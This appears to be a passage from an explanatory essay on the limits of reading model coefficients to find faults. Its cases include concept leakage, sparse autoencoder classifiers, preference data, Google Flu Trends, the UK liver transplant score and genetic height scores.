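Sparse layers preserve exactness, one of the five premises behind coefficient inspection, only for the last step of the computation. They make odd patterns easier to notice, as in the toxicity models. But they weaken the contrast with post hoc explanation, because the pictures and word clouds used to interpret the features are themselves post hoc explanations, made with LIME and similar methods. A reader who distrusts those methods for explaining a whole network has no obvious reason to trust them for explaining its features.

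### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the features before training, so nobody has to guess afterward what they represent. The names are concepts that people use to label the training images. One common dataset of bird photographs has 112 concepts, which describe the birds' visible traits. One part of the model, the encoder, predicts a score for each concept, and a second part, the head, predicts the species from those scores alone. If the head is linear, a reader sees one coefficient per concept for each species.

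Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how such a model can nevertheless mislead. In joint training, the algorithm minimises

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final label)

The encoder can reduce the second error by storing extra information in the concept scores, which is called leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the cells look). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to store information about it in the grade score.

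Suppose, for example, that the encoder's "high grade" score for patients with high-grade tumours is 0.95 if it detects signs of spread and 0.65 if it does not. Both scores count as correct predictions because they are above 0.5. If the head has a coefficient of +10 for this concept, the difference of 0.3 adds 3 to the log-odds of recommending aggressive treatment, which multiplies the odds by about 20. A doctor who reads the coefficient sees that the model favours aggressive treatment for high-grade tumours, and has no reason to object.

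*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". As the paper points out, leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm performance.

One way to expose leakage is to intervene on the concepts by replacing their predicted scores with the true values. This should improve the final prediction or leave it unchanged. In the cancer example, a doctor might confirm that a tumour with a score of 0.65 is high-grade and set the score to 1. That adds 3.5 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds of aggressive treatment by about 33, although the doctor only confirmed what the model had already predicted.

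Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classified computer-generated shapes, both with 100% accuracy on the concepts and the final label. The models differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Checking concept accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

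Poor results after an intervention are a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but good results do not rule it out. Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage directly. For concept i, their score is

max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the model's score for it and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the mutual information, or the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that the label is "yes" if either of two concepts is present, and that each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the first concept then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the label. If the model's score for that concept gives the label away completely, it removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

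Across eight datasets, the correlation between this measure and the accuracy lost under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure, based on information theory, and tests it mainly on synthetic data. A low value can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM has almost no leakage (0.002, against 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck model), but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

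The simple linear head that people want to read can cause leakage. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, the encoder can put that combination into the concept scores. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports less leakage with a non-linear head, but a reader has to study that head's effects as curves.

The most reliable remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 and train the head separately on the true concepts, which prevents the scores from carrying hidden information. This can reduce accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with rounded concepts started with far lower accuracy than models that instead penalized surplus information, and they improved more slowly when a user corrected only a few concepts.

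Some researchers think others in the field worry too much about leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the head to the named concepts can make a model much less accurate. For example, if the concepts leave out whether a cancer has spread, a model restricted to them may recommend the wrong treatment. This is a fair argument for using a leaky model, but not for inspecting its coefficients, because they don't show the reader what the hidden information is, helpful or harmful.

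Concept bottleneck models seriously weaken the premise that a harmful pattern shows up as an odd coefficient. In the pneumonia example, where a true effect of +1.35 shrank to +0.30, an expert could have objected to the size. With leakage, the fault lies in the concept score that the coefficient multiplies, so the coefficient itself can have a sensible sign and size, and skill at judging coefficients doesn't help. Rounding the concept scores restores the link between each coefficient and its concept's name, but the encoder that decides whether a concept is present remains unreadable.

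### Classifiers on sparse autoencoder features

Language models represent a piece of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list x as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each v is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and each f is the strength of one feature. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training keeps nearly all at zero for any given text. A person or another language model names a feature by examining the texts that activate it most. A linear classifier can then use the features in place of the original numbers.

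In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying basketball players and spotting front-page headlines. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the features that differed most between the two classes and compared it with an ordinary classifier trained directly on the language model's activations. The autoencoder classifiers did better on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also did worse than the ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts.

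The readable features revealed faults in the data. A single feature, which responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation, distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled as correct. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority judgement differed from the dataset's label in 25% of cases.

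Kantamneni and colleagues later found both faults with simpler methods that did not require a model with readable coefficients. They ran the ordinary classifier for AI writing on 2.8 million words and word fragments of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. An ordinary classifier also picked out the mislabelled sentences. However, the autoencoder had first led the researchers to both problems, and they acknowledge that its ready-made feature names are convenient.

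Two features in the same study had misleading labels. One identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone checking the classifier would reasonably but wrongly delete it. Another feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A reader would have accepted this feature and missed the fault.

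Language models from 2024 wrote these labels, and newer ones would probably not make the mistake about Italy. The living-room problem is harder to avoid, because the label correctly describes the English examples, and even a perfect reader could not tell from them what the feature does in French.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used named features to repair a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on a small language model to distinguish professors from nurses, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and it was impossible to tell from the labels whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

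The researchers identified the 67 autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's output. They looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote language associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the modified classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
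|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time, so the repair was almost complete. Correlated features did not take over the lost effect after retraining, whereas wheezing had taken over the effect of asthma. The researchers had removed dozens of related features at once, and deleting only the obvious ones may not be enough. *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that a classifier could still guess a person's gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time after explicit signs such as pronouns were removed.

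Marks and colleagues designed their method for cases where nobody knows the unintended signal in advance, but in this experiment they had planted the gender signal themselves, so they knew what kind of feature to expect. They also chose features by their estimated effect inside the language model, not by reading coefficients. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to coefficient inspection. It trains a sparse linear classifier on autoencoder features, ranks the features by their estimated link to the output, and has people pick out those related to gender. The results were about as good as those of Marks and colleagues, but again people knew what they were looking for.

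A feature can have a large coefficient in such a classifier without having a large effect on the language model itself. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steered the language model by changing its internal numbers along the directions of the features with the largest coefficients. The coefficients were about a hundred times larger than the effects of steering. They may describe the classifier correctly, but they are a poor guide to the effects of altering the language model.

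### Reading models of human preferences

Companies train chatbots partly on data in which people choose the better of two responses. A flaw in these data can spread to every model trained on them, so it would be useful to see which qualities people favor when they choose.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between paired responses in seven such datasets. Each autoencoder had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model named each feature, and a logistic regression estimated its effect on people's choices:

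log-odds that the first response wins = α + β × feature + γ × difference in length

The length term matters because people often prefer longer answers without saying so. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI responses, although the researchers had not included it in their survey of what people value. However, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) warns that controlling for a suspect feature such as length also removes any real quality that goes along with it.

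In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, the feature with the largest effect was "refuses user's request", which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read examples and found that many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 response pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model, which scores responses for use in training chatbots. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and the model's other abilities did not get worse. This is among the best-supported findings in the literature on coefficient inspection, because acting on the coefficient improved the model.

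Even when a feature is named correctly, a reader can misinterpret its coefficient. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggested that this happened because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people who made the choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The pattern is still dangerous, because a chatbot could learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it. A reader who attributed the pattern to indifference would look for the wrong remedy.

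Movva and colleagues test each feature's name by having a language model apply it to 300 new pairs, and keep the name if the result correlates significantly with the feature's strength. This is better than not testing, but weak names can pass. With a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, and a name with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The researchers call the names a starting point and advise people to read examples.

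The readable features also leave out part of what drives people's choices. They predict choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for an opaque reward model. Some of the difference may come from patterns that have no coefficient in the readable model.

Even when the names are clear, a reader's approval can be a poor guide to whether the coefficients are right. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a linear model of their own preferences. Participants made 20 choices between films or between answers to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some saw statements about what it implied, such as a liking for emotional films, and could keep or remove each one. For the dilemmas, these corrections made the model 4.5 percentage points better at predicting choices it had not seen. For films, they made no measurable difference, yet participants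 clearly preferred the corrected profile. A version that let people adjust the strength of each statement improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People presumably know their own taste in films better than most experts know their subject, so an expert's satisfaction with a model may be weak evidence that its coefficients are right.

Classifiers built on autoencoder features thus make odd patterns fairly easy to notice, and researchers who read them found the full stops, the refusals and the gender features. It is harder to tell whether an odd pattern is harmful, because the feature's name may be wrong. One of the ten most prominent features in *SparseRM* (2025), a preference model applied there to truthfulness, is named "Concluding or summarizing statements". A reader cannot tell from the name whether the model relies on a spurious cue or the feature is mislabeled,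 and has to go back to the texts that activate it. An analyst can do the same with an opaque classifier, which is how Kantamneni and colleagues found the full stops a second time.

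## Faults in published models that other methods found

Google Flu Trends, the British formula for allocating donor livers and genetic scores for height are all linear models or close relatives of them. Each had a serious fault that was found by some means other than reading its coefficients. These models had many more expert users than the 1990s pneumonia project, where the patterns for chest pain and lung disease went unrecognised but nobody reported having looked for them. Because the three cases were picked for their faults, they can't be used to estimate how often inspection fails, only to show where faults can occur in a readable model.

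### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, but one to two weeks late, whereas Google could count searches almost immediately. The model has a single coefficient:

log-odds of I = α × log-odds of Q + error

I is the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of Google searches that match a list of 45 queries.

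The coefficient α is positive, as anyone would expect, so it gives a reader almost nothing to judge. Any fault had to be in the list of searches. Google's engineers had scored 50 million common searches by how well each one tracked the official figures in nine regions. They then added up the top-scoring searches and stopped at 45, where the fit to held-out data was best. All 45 seemed to concern flu or related illnesses. Others in the top 100 did not, such as searches about high school basketball, which is played in the same months that flu spreads. The cut-off happened to exclude the basketball searches without anyone having to object to them.

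The basketball searches still pointed to a flaw in the method, which gives a high rank to any search that rises in winter, including medical searches that have little to do with flu. A reader would remove basketball from the list but keep "pneumonia". The usual accuracy test could not distinguish searches related to flu from those that only rise in the same season, because the held-out data came from another ordinary flu season. The model's estimates for that season had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

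In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the model's estimates with the CDC's. From March to August 2009 the correlation was only 0.29. From March to December it was 0.91, about the same as in earlier years, even though the typical error had tripled. A correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, so it can stay high while one of them is far too low.

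Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also grouped the searches by type. The table shows each type's share of total search volume in the original model and in the version that replaced it in September 2009.

| Type of search | Example | Original model | 2009 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu | "pnumonia" (a common misspelling) | 42% | 6% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
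| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Specific flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| Symptom of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Name for flu | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

Google never published the full list of 45 searches, so outsiders could not have inspected it in 2008. Google's engineers could have, and they would have found nothing absurd, since every type of search on it has some connection with flu. But only 8% of the search volume came from searches for flu symptoms, while nearly half came from searches about complications. Someone who had added up these shares might have asked whether a new strain would lead people to search for the same complications. The new strain in 2009 did not, and searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia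 fell well short of the official figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking them. Cook and colleagues add that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer.

Inspection could have raised a useful question about the original Google Flu Trends model, though only data from an unusual outbreak could answer it. The updated model is a harder case for inspection. Its 160 or so searches were mostly about flu symptoms, and 72% of them contained the word "flu". A reader would have preferred it to the original, but it overestimated flu where the original had underestimated it. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and in the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the official figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that they also put that winter's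 peak three weeks late.

Nobody has established why the model overestimated flu for two years. Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, but that does not easily explain errors that lasted so long. Google had also begun to suggest related searches in June 2011 and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms in February 2012. Both changes could have produced more flu searches from the same amount of flu. If the coefficient α is close to 1, doubling the odds of a flu search doubles the estimated odds that a visit is for flu, whether or not more people are ill. The coefficient may have been right for the years it was fitted to, and inspecting it in 2012 would not have revealed that the search page had changed.

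Comparison with outside data exposed both failures. For example, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten years of estimates with public health surveillance. A simple projection from old CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained information that the old figures lacked. Google could have run this comparison every week, because the official figures arrived soon after its own.

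### The liver score and patients with cancer

Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults on the UK's waiting list whenever a suitable liver from a brain-dead donor becomes available. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score is a difference between two predictions:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

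Each prediction comes from a Cox model, a relative of logistic regression for the time until an event. It predicts the hazard, which is the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive:

hazard = baseline hazard × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ)

Official tables usually give the hazard ratio, e^β, instead of β. A ratio of 1.2 means that each additional unit of the feature raises the hazard by 20%, and a ratio below 1 means that each additional unit lowers it. The baseline hazard corresponds to the intercept, but it is a function of time.

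The scheme uses four of these models. Two predict survival on the waiting list, one for patients with liver cancer and one for everyone else, and the other two predict survival after a transplant. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, gives their hazard ratios.

A doctor who checked the original cancer model for the waiting list would have been reassured. The ratio was 1.21 for each extra centimetre of tumour, 1.21 for having two tumours instead of one, and 1.08 per unit of the logarithm of AFP, a blood marker of liver cancer. None of these ratios was statistically significant, but all were in the expected direction.

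Yet the formula as a whole predicted that patients would live longer if they had cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and recalculated their scores. A small tumour roughly doubled the typical patient's predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the score and the chance of an offer. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

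There is no coefficient for having cancer, because patients with and without it go into different models. To see the effect of cancer, a reader has to compare the models' complete predictions, including the two baselines. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suggest this may be why the problem went undetected for so long. They argue that the problem is not obvious from the coefficients and that only a simulated patient population can reveal it.

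The second half of that claim is too strong. Anyone with a calculator for the score could have entered one patient twice, with and without cancer, and compared the results. The problem first came up through counting, when the committee that monitored the scheme noticed how few offers were going to cancer patients. In November 2019, more than three years before Attia and colleagues published their letter, the official Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working unit to re-examine the models. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter, was also a member of the unit.

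The tables did contain a clue, in the hazard ratios for the year in which a patient joined the list. The original models had a separate ratio for each year, and the scheme assigned patients who joined after the data ended in 2012 to the baseline year, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The formula therefore treated new patients without cancer as if they had joined in the most dangerous year in the data, since the later years had ratios between 0.21 and 0.80. It treated new cancer patients as if they had joined in a relatively safe year. Their ratios were 1.96 for 2010 and 2.56 for 2011, although 2012 was safer than the baseline at 0.71.

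An accompanying results paper from NHS Blood and Transplant reported simulations that show how much this mattered. The simulations replayed a year of the scheme, with 556 livers to allocate and 1,194 patients on the list, 21% of whom had cancer. The three simulations below used the same models and differed only in the baseline years.

| Baseline year, no cancer | Baseline year, cancer | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first |
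|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2009 (as in the original scheme) | 26 |
| 2012 | 2012 | 30 |
| 2006 | 2011 | 104 |

Moving both baselines to 2012 changed little because the ratios for that year were almost the same in both models (0.67 and 0.71). Moving only the cancer baseline to 2011 (ratio 2.56) quadrupled the number of livers. A reader of the original tables could have predicted this pattern, but only if they knew where the formula put new patients. Ratios for calendar years look like administrative details, and a doctor has no medical reason to expect one value over another.

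The working unit eventually replaced the baselines from the waiting-list data with curves built from published survival figures. Few people are still waiting after two years, so the waiting-list data contain little information about years three to five. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians estimated that, with the new curves, cancer patients would rank first for 82 of the 556 livers, or 15%.

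Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. The official tables show that they were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, but had much better liver function. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre against 57. Since the models adjust for bilirubin, this difference alone would not explain why they predict longer survival for the same patient when cancer is added. Doctors also put cancer patients on the list only if their tumours are limited, so the data leave out the people for whom cancer is most dangerous.

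### What the liver tables would have told a careful reader

The same tables show that a published model can be hard to read even when its form is simple. In the original waiting-list model for patients without cancer, age has a hazard ratio of 0.85 per year. Read alone, this means that a patient's risk of dying falls by 15% with each year of age. The model also contains the square of age, which is supposed to bend the curve upwards, but its hazard ratio is printed as 1.00.

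Because the ratios in the table are rounded, readers can't tell from it whether older patients are at more or less risk. For example, if the model uses age in plain years, a ratio of 1.0015 for age squared would give a 60-year-old 0.44 times the hazard of a 30-year-old, while a ratio of 1.0025 would give 6.5 times the hazard. Both ratios appear as 1.00 in the table. The score itself uses unrounded values, so a calculator can show which direction is correct.

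The hazard ratios for bilirubin look even stranger, at 0.44 in the original model for patients without cancer and 32,640 in the one for patients with it. Neither number means much on its own, because both models also include a term that multiplies bilirubin by the level of sodium in the blood. For a cancer patient with a typical sodium of 138, the two terms together give a ratio of about 1.5 for each unit of log bilirubin, which is medically sensible, although the printed figures are rounded and are compatible with anything from 0.7 to 3.1. NHS Blood and Transplant warns readers not to interpret the main effects of features that also appear in such products. A reader who missed the warning would wrongly report the largest number in the table as a fault.

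The labels for two ratios appear to be swapped in the updated model that the working unit recommended. The table gives 61.58 for creatinine and 2.45 for bilirubin, whereas a fuller version of the same model has 2.49 for creatinine and 62.85 for bilirubin. This is probably a typing error with no effect on patients. People who inspect a published model are often reading a document about it, which can contain its own errors.

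One questionable hazard ratio in the recommended model is easy to spot by reading the coefficients. Patients who were in hospital when they joined the list have a ratio of 0.55 compared with those at home, so being ill enough for a hospital bed seems to cut the risk of dying almost in half. In the original model the ratio was 0.98. The methods paper gives the new figure without comment, and the unit's rule was to keep statistically significant factors, which included this one (p = 0.04). Extra care might explain the lower ratio, as with asthma and pneumonia. Or the sickest hospital patients may have received transplants quickly and so left the data before they could die on the list, which would mean that the statistical correction for early transplants did not fully work.

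### The liver score and younger patients

The disadvantage to younger patients is a different fault. It comes from the words "in the next five years", so even careful inspection of the coefficients would not have revealed it.

In an invented example of the effect, a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 33 with one. A 65-year-old would live 1 more year without a transplant and 13 with one.

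| | Full gain from a transplant | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 30 years | 2 years |
| 65-year-old | 12 years | 4 years |

The cap reverses the order. It does so even though every prediction in the example is perfectly accurate.

Scores for real patients follow the same pattern. Researchers calculated scores for 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, using synthetic data for some of the formula's inputs. The median score was 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups had equally severe liver disease on three standard scales.

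| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |

Almost the whole gap comes from the waiting-list prediction. The post-transplant predictions for both groups are close to the maximum of 1,826 days. Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of all patients survive five years after a transplant, so this half of the formula hardly affects the ranking. If the risk is constant over time, a patient with an 85% chance of surviving five years can expect to live about 4.6 of them, and doubling the hazard would reduce this to about 4.3. The original post-transplant models had more than 30 factors each, but inspecting their coefficients would have revealed little about what decides who gets a liver.

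The age terms in the waiting-list model may be sound, since older patients with failing livers probably do die sooner. A doctor who plotted the age curve would see risk rising with age and accept it as plausible, even though the curve pushes younger patients down the list.

People found this fault without using statistics. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that had read the definition of the outcome and objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients stood to gain. The developers had chosen five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had discovered the bias through an online calculator for the score. She did not need the coefficients because she could change the inputs and see the result.

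Whether this counts as a fault depends on the scheme's purpose. NHS Blood and Transplant expected it to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, but these aims can conflict. If younger patients can wait longer, giving livers to older patients first may prevent deaths, and short-term mortality on the list did fall after 2018. But the score is a poor measure of the first aim, and it puts some younger patients at a serious disadvantage. Many younger patients in the Edinburgh data needed to be critically ill before their score was likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach that score before they met the minimum criteria for a transplant. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

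The prediction of 861 days is also uncertain. Hardly anyone waits that long, so it rests partly on extrapolation.

The fix for cancer patients made things slightly worse for young patients. NHS Blood and Transplant switched to updated estimates on 4 October 2022 and kept the five-year horizon. Earlier simulations of the recommended update covered a year in which 51% of patients aged 17 to 29 had actually received a liver. Under the new estimates, that share would fall to 39%, while the share for patients in their sixties would rise from 55% to 63%. The results paper attributes the shift to the higher priority for cancer patients, who tend to be older.

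In September 2025, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* repeated the objection made ten years earlier. It asked a formal review of the scheme to give more weight to years of life beyond the cap, now that longer records exist. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating which changes to make after the review.

### Genetic scores for height

The liver models have a few dozen coefficients each, whereas a genetic score for height can have thousands, and readers have no expectation of what any one of them should be.

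At many places in human DNA, people carry zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. Geneticists estimate each variant's association with height in a separate regression across a large sample, then add up the results:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ

Each g is the number of copies a person carries, and each β is the estimated difference in height per copy. The coefficients are usually tiny, and geneticists share them freely.

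For several years, researchers compared populations' genetic scores for height using coefficients from GIANT, a consortium that pooled data on 253,288 people from 79 studies. Northern Europeans scored higher than southern Europeans, and the gap grew when researchers included variants with weaker evidence of a link to height. They concluded that natural selection had favoured tallness in the north.

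*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with coefficients from UK Biobank, a single study of 336,474 people of mostly British ancestry. Some of its authors had worked on the earlier papers. The differences between populations became much smaller, and the order of the populations changed. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) independently reached much the same result.

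The two sets of coefficients agreed closely, with a genetic correlation of 0.94, but many of the GIANT coefficients shared a small error. If people in the north are taller partly because of their diet, any variant that is more common there will seem to add to height, even if it has no effect. Geneticists call this form of confounding population stratification. They try to correct for it with measures of ancestry, but the correction works less well in small studies, and GIANT had pooled many of those.

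Invented numbers show how such small errors add up. Take a score with 1,700 variants. For each, one version is 5 percentage points more common in the north, so the average northerner carries 0.1 more copies of it. Stratification makes the coefficient for that version 0.1 millimetres too high. The error in the north–south difference is then

1,700 × 0.1 copies × 0.1 mm = 17 mm

If the errors were equally large but fell in random directions, they would mostly cancel and leave about 0.4 mm (0.01 × √1,700). Nobody could object to a coefficient for being a tenth of a millimetre too high, so a reader who checked all 1,700 individually would accept them all and still be nearly two centimetres out on the comparison between populations.

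The shared error would hardly matter for predicting which of two people from the same town is taller. It becomes serious when someone uses the score to compare groups of different ancestry, because the error varies with ancestry.

Sohail and colleagues did find the bias in the coefficients, but they used a statistical test rather than reading the coefficients one at a time. They took the main patterns of ancestry in a worldwide panel of genomes, calculated how strongly each variant follows each pattern, and correlated this with the variant's coefficient. In GIANT, the two were clearly related for several patterns, and variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have positive coefficients for height. The UK Biobank data showed no such relation. This is a form of coefficient inspection, but it was done by computer, used outside information about every variant, and looked for a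 specific problem the researchers already suspected.

Comparing siblings is a stricter test. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA at random, and siblings usually share a region, a diet and ancestors. If the sibling with more copies of a variant tends to be taller, differences between populations can't be the reason. When Sohail and colleagues estimated coefficients from siblings in UK Biobank, the evidence of selection across the whole range of variants was no longer significant.

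For some years, an earlier set of coefficients estimated from siblings had supported what turned out to be a false claim of selection. Sohail and colleagues found that these coefficients also followed ancestry, which comparing siblings should prevent. The cause was probably a technical error in that dataset. Its creators released a corrected version in November 2018, and the signal of selection disappeared when the corrected coefficients were used.

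The later *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* recovered some of the signal. It compared the strength of each variant's association with height to a measure of whether the height-increasing version has spread over the past 2,000 years. The correlation was 0.022 with ordinary coefficients and 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) with sibling-based ones. Sohail and colleagues had found 0.078 on a similar measure with the GIANT data. Selection may well have acted on height, but the original evidence greatly overstated it. In *Why structure matters*, Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019) urge great care with any claim about the genetic basis of human differences that rests on such studies.

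### Which check finds which fault

These faults sit in different places, and the checks that exposed them are not interchangeable.

| Where the fault lies | Case | What a reader of the coefficients sees | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of outcome | Flu Trends predicts visits to doctors, not infections | Nothing unusual | Comparison with laboratory-confirmed cases |
| Horizon | The liver score ignores everything after five years | A plausible age effect | Audit of scores and waiting times by age |
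| Baselines of separate models | Cancer appears to prolong life | Tumour effects with the right signs | Count of offers by disease, simulated patients with and without cancer |
| Change over time | People's searches, and Google's search page, changed | One positive number | Continuous comparison with official figures |
| Many coefficients at once | Height scores absorb differences between populations | Thousands of tiny numbers | A second dataset, comparison of siblings |

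The flu model's choice of outcome did less damage than the other faults. Cook and colleagues note that official figures on doctor visits depend partly on how readily people seek care, which changed during the pandemic, and they call for validation against confirmed infections. Narayanan and colleagues see the liver score's time horizon as an example of the same general problem, a mismatch between what a model predicts and what its users want to know.

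Outside validation, which worked well for the flu model, would not have helped younger liver patients. It tests whether predictions are accurate, but a model can predict five-year survival perfectly and still rank patients by the wrong quantity. It would have helped cancer patients only if someone had validated the two waiting-list models against each other at the same level of liver function. That would have been difficult because so few patients wait long enough to show which prediction was right.

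A subgroup audit needs no such follow-up because it counts who benefits from the model's decisions. Its weakness is that somebody must choose the groups and decide whether a difference is acceptable. The committee that counted offers to cancer patients treated the shortfall as a defect and had the models rebuilt. Simulations for the rebuilt models showed fewer livers going to young patients, but the working unit recommended the change anyway because it attributed the shift to fairer treatment of cancer patients. People who read coefficients must also notice a pattern and then judge it, and an audit makes only the noticing easier.

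Simulating decisions goes further because it can cover patients who do not exist yet. Changing one fact about a patient and recalculating the score shows the combined effect of every coefficient, baseline and cap. Analysts test for concept leakage in a similar way, by replacing a model's concept scores with the true values. But a simulation reveals only the results that someone decides to tabulate. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the scheme's developers simulated allocation on a separate group of patients. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the simulations run before launch already contained clear signs that predicted survival after a transplant was hardly affecting the ranking, about a decade before anyone reported it.

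Simulation would also not have revealed the faults in Flu Trends or the height scores. Entering a made-up rise in searches would only have confirmed that the Flu Trends estimate goes up, and recalculating a height score with one variant changed only returns that variant's coefficient. In both cases the model computes what its developers intended, and the error lies in how its numbers relate to the outside world.

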